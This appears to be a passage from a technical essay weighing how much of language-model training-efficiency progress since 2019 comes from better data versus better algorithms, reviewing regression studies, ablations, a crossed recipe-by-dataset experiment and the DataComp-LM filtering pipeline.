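Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which they may do by training on the leader's outputs. *Rosetta Stone* tries to exclude distilled models, whereas Scher deliberately includes them because existing models will in practice help to train new ones. Some of the gap between 6 and 16 could therefore come from training on text from a stronger model, whose own training compute is not counted. But adding distilled models to the *Rosetta Stone* analysis barely changed its result. Either distillation matters less than one might expect, or its team could not tell which models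 were distilled. The paper concedes that public information often does not show this.

A commenter on the essay objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they answer. Scher accepted benchmark tuning as an important limitation. Such tuning is partly a matter of data, because training on text that closely resembles a benchmark can raise scores far more than it improves performance on real work.

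Policy papers now cite a wide range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year.

### Differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues let the efficiency of each developer differ. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their regression is:

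ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after correcting for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute, calculated as 6ND. The term δ is shared by all models released in the same period, ν is shared by all models from the same developer, and ε is the remainder for each model.

Dividing any of the last three terms by β_c and raising 10 to the result turns it into a compute multiplier. For July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692 and β_c is 0.789, so the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, compared with the year to September 2023. They call this shared algorithmic progress. It doesn't translate well into a yearly rate, because δ is slightly higher for the months in between, at 0.702, so the estimates show a single jump and then no further progress.

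Better data can affect every term:

| Term | Estimate | Gains from data that it can include |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, β_c log₁₀ C | Tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds | More tokens; better text, if larger runs tend to get it |
| Period, δ | 7.5-fold | Public datasets and filtering methods that many developers adopt |
| Developer, ν | From 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, relative to small developers | Private datasets; text from the developer's own stronger models |
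| Individual model, ε | 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles for major developers | A model's own data mix or fine-tuning examples; improvements in a developer's data over time |

None of these terms isolates the effect of better data. The name "shared algorithmic progress" is misleading because a better public dataset would raise δ just as a better optimiser would.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 2.5. They attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress, 0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual models. Compute contributes the most because it grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the figure is an outside estimate. If it is too high, so is the contribution attributed to compute,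 and GPT-4.5 was more efficient than it seems. Leaving out all the models with compute estimates from that source did not change the general pattern.

This result suggests that no combination of data and algorithms has come close to replacing a 5,000-fold increase in compute. It does not show that data matters little at the frontier, because extra tokens count as compute, and if developers save their best text for their largest runs, β_c includes some of the benefit of quality.

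Microsoft's developer multiplier of 60.5 may be some evidence for the importance of data, since its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text. But 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate that text, and the advantage may be specific to small models. In the full sample, the coefficients make Microsoft about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the larger half of the major developers' models, that ratio was about 1.3.

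A similar problem affects their comparison of the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute requirement fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model, and the lower figure leaves out the compute already used to train that larger model.

The 41-fold spread compares models from the same developers after allowing for their release dates. On MATH Level 5, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. More mathematical training data would be an obvious way to do this, though a better fine-tuning method could have the same effect. The effect of fine-tuning data is especially likely to end up in ε. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same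 base models, and most developers do not say how many tokens they used for fine-tuning. Without that number, a fine-tuned model has the same C as its base model, even if its score is much higher.

### What could explain such fast progress

In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. His guess includes post-training, which most of the estimates capture poorly because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. It is higher than the 3 times a year usually quoted from his 2024 study. After an update to the data, he now gives that study's confidence interval as 1.5 to 64 times. A simple comparison of two models gives a rate closer to the older figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU,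 which implies that the compute needed fell 2 to 5 times a year.

Ho finds the faster rates hard to reconcile with what developers have invented. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3's architecture differs in several respects, but he doubts that these changes could account for a millionfold gain. One of the two explanations he considers plausible is that most of the gain comes from better data, particularly synthetic data and distillation.

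The regressions Ho reviews cannot confirm that better data explains the progress, since none of them measures data quality. The other explanation is that a few algorithmic changes bring much larger gains at high compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Ho concludes that both play an important role, but he is not convinced that either explanation fits the numbers. Studies that try to exclude distillation and synthetic text do not find much slower progress, as would be expected if these were the main cause.

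## Subtracting the known algorithmic gains

Since regressions can't isolate the effect of better data, another approach is to measure how much algorithms contributed and see how much progress is left over. If total software progress gives a compute multiplier of T and the known algorithmic changes give A, a factor of T/A remains. Data's share on a log scale is then at most log(T/A)/log T. But the remainder also includes gains from algorithms nobody counted and any errors in T or A.

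### Similar architectures, very different performance

Beren Millidge made an informal version of this argument in 2025, in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. In his experience, few recent algorithmic changes had a massive impact. His main exceptions are mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he notes that both depend heavily on their datasets.

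Millidge's best example is Qwen3, a model family Alibaba released in 2025. He describes its architecture and training setup as practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Yet he estimates that Llama 2 would have needed orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3's performance. He therefore credits the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

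This subtraction is rough. Millidge says that Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and extra tokens count as compute, but he does not estimate how much of the difference remains after accounting for them. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and may be missing key factors. To test where the gains come from, he proposed training a 2022 model recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute each time.

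### Removing one improvement at a time

To estimate the algorithmic gains, Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it helped. They used a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer rather than its output | 1.87 |
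| AdamW optimiser in place of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function in place of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

They also reverted four components together (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule) to build a "Retro" transformer resembling the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Their comparison with the LSTM showed the same pattern, with a combined gain of 7.9 rather than 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it. Anyone who multiplies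 published ablation results is therefore likely to credit algorithms with too much and leave too little for data.

The measured gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues also included rough figures from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each token, 1.6 for better tokenisers and 3 for better data. They still reached a total of only about 76 at small scale, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. They found that some algorithmic gains grow with compute, which explains the gap better than data does.

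### Two gains that grow with compute

To measure this growth, they trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. With C as training compute and 1.9 as the loss floor, they fitted these curves:

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, which suggests that improvements to transformers since 2017 give roughly the same multiplier at any scale.

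The other gain that grows with compute comes from dividing the compute better between parameters and tokens. Before Hoffmann and colleagues published their results, an influential rule from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI was to increase parameters as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The two should grow at about the same rate. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting this mistake improves compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they use for 2023. They used the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the corrected constants, the 3.7 becomes about 2.4.

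At the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total as follows:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7-fold from correcting that rule
- 2.6-fold from mixture-of-experts and the other changes that work equally well at any scale

Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale. Most of the progress in this reconstruction therefore came from using two ideas with more compute, and comparatively little came from steadily inventing new ones.

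### How much is left for data

A gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than one of 22,000-fold. If better data accounted for the whole gap, its share of the total would be log 6.5 / log 22,000, or about 19%. An earlier version of the study, which Gundlach and colleagues summarised for ICML 2026, explained a gain of 6,930-fold. That left a gap of about 3-fold, so data's share would be at most 12%.

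Better data could explain the gap, but so could tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents Gundlach and colleagues used, and they do not claim that data fills it. They ran no experiments on datasets. Instead, they relied on DataComp-LM, a large comparison which found that most older web datasets were within about 3-fold of each other in compute efficiency, and estimated that data contributed no more than that. They left this estimate out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. Including it would have raised the total to about 10,000-fold and reduced the gap to 2.2-fold.

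The remainder is also very sensitive to the difference between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed:

| Version | Gain from algorithms | Gap to 22,000 | Data's log share if it fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 6,930 | 3.2 | 12% |
| Revised version | 3,360 | 6.5 | 19% |
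| Revised, difference 25% smaller | 485 | 45 | 38% |
| Revised, difference 25% larger | 35,860 | None | None |

In the last row, algorithms explain more than all of the progress. The same would happen if selection bias had inflated the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of ten. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the reconstruction relies on "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. He also points out that models kept improving in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain this, and he thinks better data probably can.

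Even a precise remainder would not set an upper limit on data's contribution to benchmark scores, because both Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues measured loss, which reflects only part of the improvement from better data. The person who shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong at first misread the Gundlach study as evidence about data's role. In the discussion of the essay, a co-author of the study replied that the team did not claim that data must make up the gap, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly. The co-author added that compute multipliers based on loss miss many important innovations, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions.

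### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Steven Byrnes attempted a broader accounting in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, though he stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen hyperparameters, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He counts several other kinds of progress separately, including techniques that let models handle longer texts, which he could not quantify. Engineers also adapt training to particular hardware, but he argues that these gains are limited because chip utilisation cannot exceed 100%. He suspects that faster estimates, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain per year, partly count growth in compute twice.

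Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, an open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy calculates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. His own model beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $73. Karpathy credits this 600-fold saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing it among them. Byrnes suggested a division:

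| Source of saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 25% |
| Optimisations for the hardware | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% |

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce training compute, since the other two factors make each operation cheaper. Data accounts for 56% of that 40-fold reduction. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational pages. Byrnes would be shocked if this difference had not played a major role, because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning.

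His figure of 8 is a guess. He chose it and the other factors so that they multiply to 600. If hardware had become 12 times cheaper instead of 6, the same calculation would leave a factor of 4 for data.

The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* documentation also includes a direct comparison of two datasets. In March 2026, a contributor replaced the training data with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The new data was the only change listed for this 1.37-fold gain, although the new model also beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin. Both datasets were modern and curated, so the comparison doesn't measure how much data had improved since 2019.

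*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), an essay by a co-author of the Gundlach study, arrives at a lower figure for data. It analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every contestant uses the same dataset, so better data can't explain the gains. The results imply that algorithms alone produced gains of about 1.6-fold a year, or about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026. For 2019 to 2023, this pace gives a 6.8-fold gain, well above the 2.9-fold gain that the ablation study predicts. The essay gives several possible reasons for the gap, including tricks that work only in small models, but says the study probably missed some innovations. Some of the remaining gain that appears to come from data may therefore come from algorithms the study didn't count.

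To estimate the effect of data, the essay uses Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. OpenAI had used perhaps 100 billion, but probably went over the same text about ten times, with diminishing returns. Allowing for this, the co-author guesses that better text gave a 2- to 4-fold gain at the same dataset size. Algorithms gave a 30-fold gain, so data's share of the combined gain is 17–29% on a log scale. Including better use of data, such as avoiding repetition and choosing a better dataset size, raises data's contribution to about 10-fold and its share to 40%. The co-author concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it", but is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath,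 a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

### Why Gopher beat newer models

A dispute in the comments on Byrnes's essay shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a gain by elimination. One commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind split its compute between model size and data using Kaplan's flawed rule. None of the three developers used distillation or text written to resemble benchmarks. The commenter took this as evidence that large efficiency gains are possible without either, but could find no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the difference.

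Byrnes replied that better data could explain it. DeepMind's text collection, MassiveText, contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, the public collection used to train the other two families. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training data. MassiveText also included many news articles. Byrnes accepts that DeepMind may instead have had better-tuned hyperparameters or unpublished techniques, but he thinks the comparison slightly favours data, because the oldest model performed best. The developers of the newer models could use two more years of published research. That is a good argument against published algorithms as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out private expertise.

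Settling the matter would require training one model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile and another with Pythia's recipe on MassiveText. Millidge proposed essentially this experiment, and Patel and Han ran a version of it with public datasets for *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

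## Retraining old and new recipes on old and new datasets

A crossed design is an experiment that tries every combination of its factors. The smallest one for this question has four models: the old recipe on old data, the old recipe on new data, the new recipe on old data, and the new recipe on new data. Published models mostly resemble the first and the last, because developers tend to update their recipes and data together. Researchers need the two mixed models to separate the effects of recipe and data, but developers have little commercial reason to train them.

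Researchers using regressions have to infer how models that pair an old recipe with new data, or a new recipe with old data, would have performed. Regressions are also open to the selection bias that Gundlach and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt the 22,000-fold estimate. In a crossed experiment, researchers choose the compute and can give every combination the same amount.

Experiments that vary only one factor share this advantage and cost less. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* uses one recipe to train models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on eight text datasets. The NanoGPT speedrun, the subject of *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, keeps the dataset fixed and varies the recipe. Neither can show whether better data helps a good recipe as much as a poor one. Researchers need to know this to divide a gain properly between data and recipe when both improve.

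### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested combinations of model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year, which makes 49 possible pairs. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in features such as optimiser, position encoding, normalisation, activation function and initial parameter values.

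The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training set and has only about 9 billion tokens. Newer datasets draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use much more sophisticated filters, such as classifiers that predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, because a bad setting can make a good recipe look poor. They also repeated runs with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance.

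Because the training data varied, they compared the models by benchmark scores instead of loss. They used OLMES, a standard way of running ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than loss.

On a chart of score against compute, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves. If a model trained on the old dataset needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a certain score, and one trained on the new dataset needs 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the multiplier is 12. Both budgets are within the range Patel and Han tested. Starting from the new dataset's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP would be less reliable, because it requires extrapolating the old dataset's curve to 1.2 × 10²⁰.

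At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the measured gains were 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes. Spread evenly over six years, these are about 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from recipes. Byrnes guessed similar gains for nanochat, 8-fold from data and 5-fold from learning algorithms.

Patel and Han may have underestimated the gain from recipes. OLMo-2's developers designed their recipe for models with billions of parameters, but Patel and Han tested it on much smaller ones.

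### Do the two gains overlap?

Patel and Han report a combined gain from data and recipes of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. According to a footnote, they measured the two together between 2019 and 2025. Multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would have given about 44-fold, or 1.88-fold a year.

The two gains therefore seem to overlap, and data's share depends on how one counts:

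| Method | Credit to data | Credit to recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the overlap (44-fold total) | ×12.0 (66%) | ×3.7 (34%) |
| Data first (15-fold total) | ×12.0 (92%) | ×1.25 (8%) |
| Recipes first (15-fold total) | ×4.0 (52%) | ×3.7 (48%) |
| Shapley average of both orders | ×7.0 (72%) | ×2.1 (28%) |

With d for the data multiplier, r for the recipe multiplier and J for the joint multiplier, the Shapley share of data is:

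1/2 + log(d/r) / (2 log J)

The formula gives the direct share of 66% when J equals d × r, and 72% when J is 15. Data's share is more than half whenever d is larger than r, however much the gains overlap. The overlap raises data's share because it shrinks the total without changing the ratio of d to r.

Patel and Han do not say which recipe they held fixed when measuring the gain from data, or which dataset they held fixed when measuring the gain from recipes. If they used the 2019 versions for both, the table's second and third rows follow directly. If they used the 2025 versions, 12.0 and 3.7 are the gains from adding each improvement last, but the average is still 72%.

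A developer who already has the 2025 data gains only 1.25-fold by switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one, which matters for deciding what to work on. This gain is close to the 1.33-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern transformer over their "Retro" one, although they measured loss and changed fewer components.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a linear model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores. That is weaker evidence than it seems. On a log scale, an additive model explains 94% of the variance among just four models with multipliers of 1 (old recipe and data), 12 (new data alone), 3.7 (new recipe alone) and 15 (both), even though the joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains. The additive model fits well because most of the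 variance comes from the large difference between old and new data.

The claim of independence also concerns benchmark points, which do not convert neatly into compute, so two improvements can add exactly in points and still overlap in their compute multipliers. Suppose better data and a better recipe each add 3 points, and together they add 6. With the old data and recipe, a developer might need ten times the compute to gain the first 3 points but only a further fourfold increase to gain the next 3, because scores rise faster once a model does better than guessing. Each improvement alone would then have a multiplier of 10, but both together would have a multiplier of 40, not the 100 expected from multiplying them.

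So the 88% and the 15-fold joint gain can both be right. Some of the apparent overlap could also be noise in the benchmark scores. The finding that data contributed more than recipes is fairly reliable within this experiment, but the exact share is uncertain.

### How much depends on the test

A different set of tests could change how much better the new datasets look. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on benchmark answers, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answer after reading the question. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training).

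For each training setup, the two losses followed a curve of this form:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on two texts, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on the given dataset can reach on them. K and κ set the shape of the curve.

They then changed parts of the setup. Changing the training dataset moved the models to a clearly different curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba made little difference, even though Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the text while a transformer looks back at all the earlier tokens. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

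Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not afford to train every combination, so for each comparison they matched models on the other main factors. But their results include a small crossed experiment with two architectures and three datasets. The table shows results for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. The last column gives the benchmark average, recalculated without MMLU.

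| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark answers | The same without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.76 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has the same loss on general text as the one trained on C4, an older web dataset, but it is much better at predicting benchmark answers. This is direct evidence that studies based on loss, such as those of Ho and Gundlach, can miss gains from data.

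However, about 83% of the gap between those two models comes from MMLU. Without it, the gap shrinks from 0.74 to about 0.16, roughly the same as the gap between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu. The model trained on C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. As expected for a collection of educational pages, FineWeb-Edu helps most with exam questions. OLMES also includes MMLU, but only as one of ten benchmarks.

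Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that data curation, more than new architectures, can be the main driver of better general models. Their curves show how a model's loss relates to its performance on other tests, but not how much compute the model needed to reach that loss. They therefore don't show that data explains most of the savings in compute. The paper also recommends choosing architectures for training efficiency, which would be the source of a compute multiplier for recipes.

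The results support part of Betker's claim that models converge on their dataset, since very different architectures trained on the same text end up with similar strengths. But the results apply only to recipes that train successfully. Most of the models trained with the Adam optimiser failed to converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. These curves therefore would not show the value of a recipe that prevents such failures.

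One problem with Patel and Han's experiment is that its tests may favour newer datasets. If the makers of a filter judge text by how much it improves a model's scores on similar multiple-choice questions, some of the 12-fold gain comes from fitting the data to the tests. Architecture designers can also fit their designs to the tests, but they more often compare ideas by loss.

Small models may also be close to guessing on some benchmarks, and when a model can only guess, its accuracy can't be used to judge its data or recipe. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions that OLMES also includes. Training a 420-million-parameter model on 8.4 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice Patel and Han's largest budget.

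Patel and Han also found anomalies in their results for The Pile and for the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model. With only one dataset and one recipe for each year, an odd choice can distort the apparent trend, though not a direct comparison of 2019 with 2025. The Pile's value depends especially on the test. In the table above, models trained on it have the lowest loss on general text, partly because that average includes text from The Pile itself, but on benchmark answers they do about as well as models trained on C4. The Pile contains a lot of code, academic papers and legal documents, which are of little help on easy question-answering tests.

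### What small training runs leave out

All the models in Patel and Han's experiment use the same tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, so the 3.7-fold gain from recipes excludes tokeniser improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from these at roughly 1.6-fold. Including it would raise the gain from recipes to 5.9-fold and, ignoring the overlap, lower data's share from 66% to 58%.

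A bigger problem is that Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about an hour of computing on one H100 chip. Gundlach and colleagues traced most algorithmic progress to improvements whose benefits grow with compute, and those benefits are still small at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention as an example of a technique that became important as models grew. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major constraint, so its benefits were not obvious at first. Layer normalisation, by contrast, has helped models of all sizes.

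Small experiments can still reveal which ideas work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* pointed out that researchers discovered the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier. But at that scale, finding a good idea is much easier than measuring how much it will help in larger runs.

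Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how gains can depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts design might give a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP but a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. OLMo-2 does not use this design. If adding it gave a 4-fold gain at large scale and nothing else changed, the gain from recipes would rise from 3.7-fold to 14.8-fold, and data's share would fall to 48%. A single innovation of this kind could therefore make recipes contribute more than data.

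Patel and Han make a related argument themselves. They think the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, so it would be wrong to conclude that it mattered much less than data work. As models and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to be practical. Much of the research on models has gone into solving these problems.

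They draw on several examples from Millidge (2026), *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*. One is QK norm, which keeps the numbers inside a transformer's attention mechanism from growing too large. It makes little difference to a small model's loss but is vital for training large models reliably. Another is mixture-of-experts, which makes models sparse. Millidge puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones at about 10 trillion.

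This is a good reason not to treat the 3.7-fold gain as the full value of six years of model research. It also implies that the multiplier grows with scale. Millidge suspects that bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale until progress stops. If the old recipe cannot make use of 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of extra compute will let it match the new one, and the multiplier is infinite. Patel and Han's experiment cannot test this, because all its runs were small enough for GPT-2's recipe to handle.

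Some of Millidge's strongest examples also predate the period. GPT-2 already used attention and the residual stream, which lets a signal pass through many layers without fading. Both help explain why training at scale became possible, but they cannot add to the gain from recipes since 2019.

The same defence applies to data. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5.8 trillion tokens, or about 640 passes over OpenWebText. Larger datasets were therefore also necessary to make big training runs worthwhile. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model needs fewer tokens than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment doesn't capture the benefit of newer datasets being larger. It mostly measures how useful each token is.

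That kind of advantage may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that large models can learn from text that would waste a small model's capacity, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that unfiltered text beats filtered text with enough compute. At frontier scale, the gain from data could therefore be smaller than 12-fold while the gain from recipes is larger than 3.7-fold.

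Leaving out synthetic text and expert-written material has the opposite effect. Developers use synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han did not investigate whether it can extend a dataset without making models worse. If it can, their experiment understates how much data has contributed to recent models.

These omissions could easily outweigh the gains that Patel and Han measured. If software progress from 2019 to 2025 ran at the commonly quoted rate of threefold a year, it would total about 730-fold, and the 15-fold joint gain would account for only 41% of it on a log scale. Data's 72% share applies only to that 41%, so its share of the total could range from 29%, if recipes produced all the rest, to 88%, if data did.

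## Compute multipliers reported for curated datasets

Patel and Han's 12-fold gain is between a dataset from 2019 and one from 2025. Dataset builders also publish compute multipliers, but they usually compare their dataset with a much closer competitor. They train models on each dataset with the same recipe and compare the compute needed to reach the same score. If the models are the same size, they can compare the number of training tokens instead.

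### The reference experiment

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest public experiments of this kind, *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed a training recipe at each of five scales, from a 412-million-parameter model trained with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Other researchers can submit datasets but may not change the training code. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments themselves and judged the models mainly on MMLU and on CORE, the 22-benchmark score that Karpathy uses for nanochat. CORE scores range from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect performance.

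A fixed training recipe is a fair way to compare datasets only if their ranking doesn't depend on the recipe. Li and colleagues trained models on three datasets with five settings of learning rate and weight decay, and the ranking was the same each time. The ranking also changed little when they switched to the Mamba architecture.

The size of the gap depended on the learning rate. With a low rate, a learned filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 38.3 to 41.0. With a higher rate, which was better for both datasets, the filter raised it from 39.7 to 44.1. In this small crossed experiment, good data and good tuning reinforced each other, whereas Patel and Han's gains overlapped. Tests with a badly tuned recipe can therefore understate the benefit of better data.

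### From web pages to training text

The best dataset from these experiments is called DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues made it in four steps:

1. **Text extraction.** Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it is full of menus and copyright notices. In one example, a 1990 newspaper list of flea markets is buried under the site's navigation links. A better extractor roughly halved the length of the average page and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1.
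2. **Heuristic rules.** These remove pages that are not in English, pages that repeat themselves, and pages with fewer than two common words such as "the" or "with". Mohri and colleagues reran the filters on a random sample of the pool, and 13% of the tokens survived this step.
3. **Deduplication.** A program keeps a compact record of the 13-token sequences it has already seen. It deletes a paragraph, or a whole page, if more than 80% of its sequences are in the record. In a small test, deduplication of this kind removed 26% of the tokens and raised CORE from 24.7 to 26.8.
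4. **Learned classifier.** A very simple classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words, scores each page. Li and colleagues trained it to tell 200,000 good examples from 200,000 ordinary web pages, then kept the top 10% of pages. In a comparison of filters, this one raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2.

The result has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Mohri and colleagues' rerun kept 2.1%, probably because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

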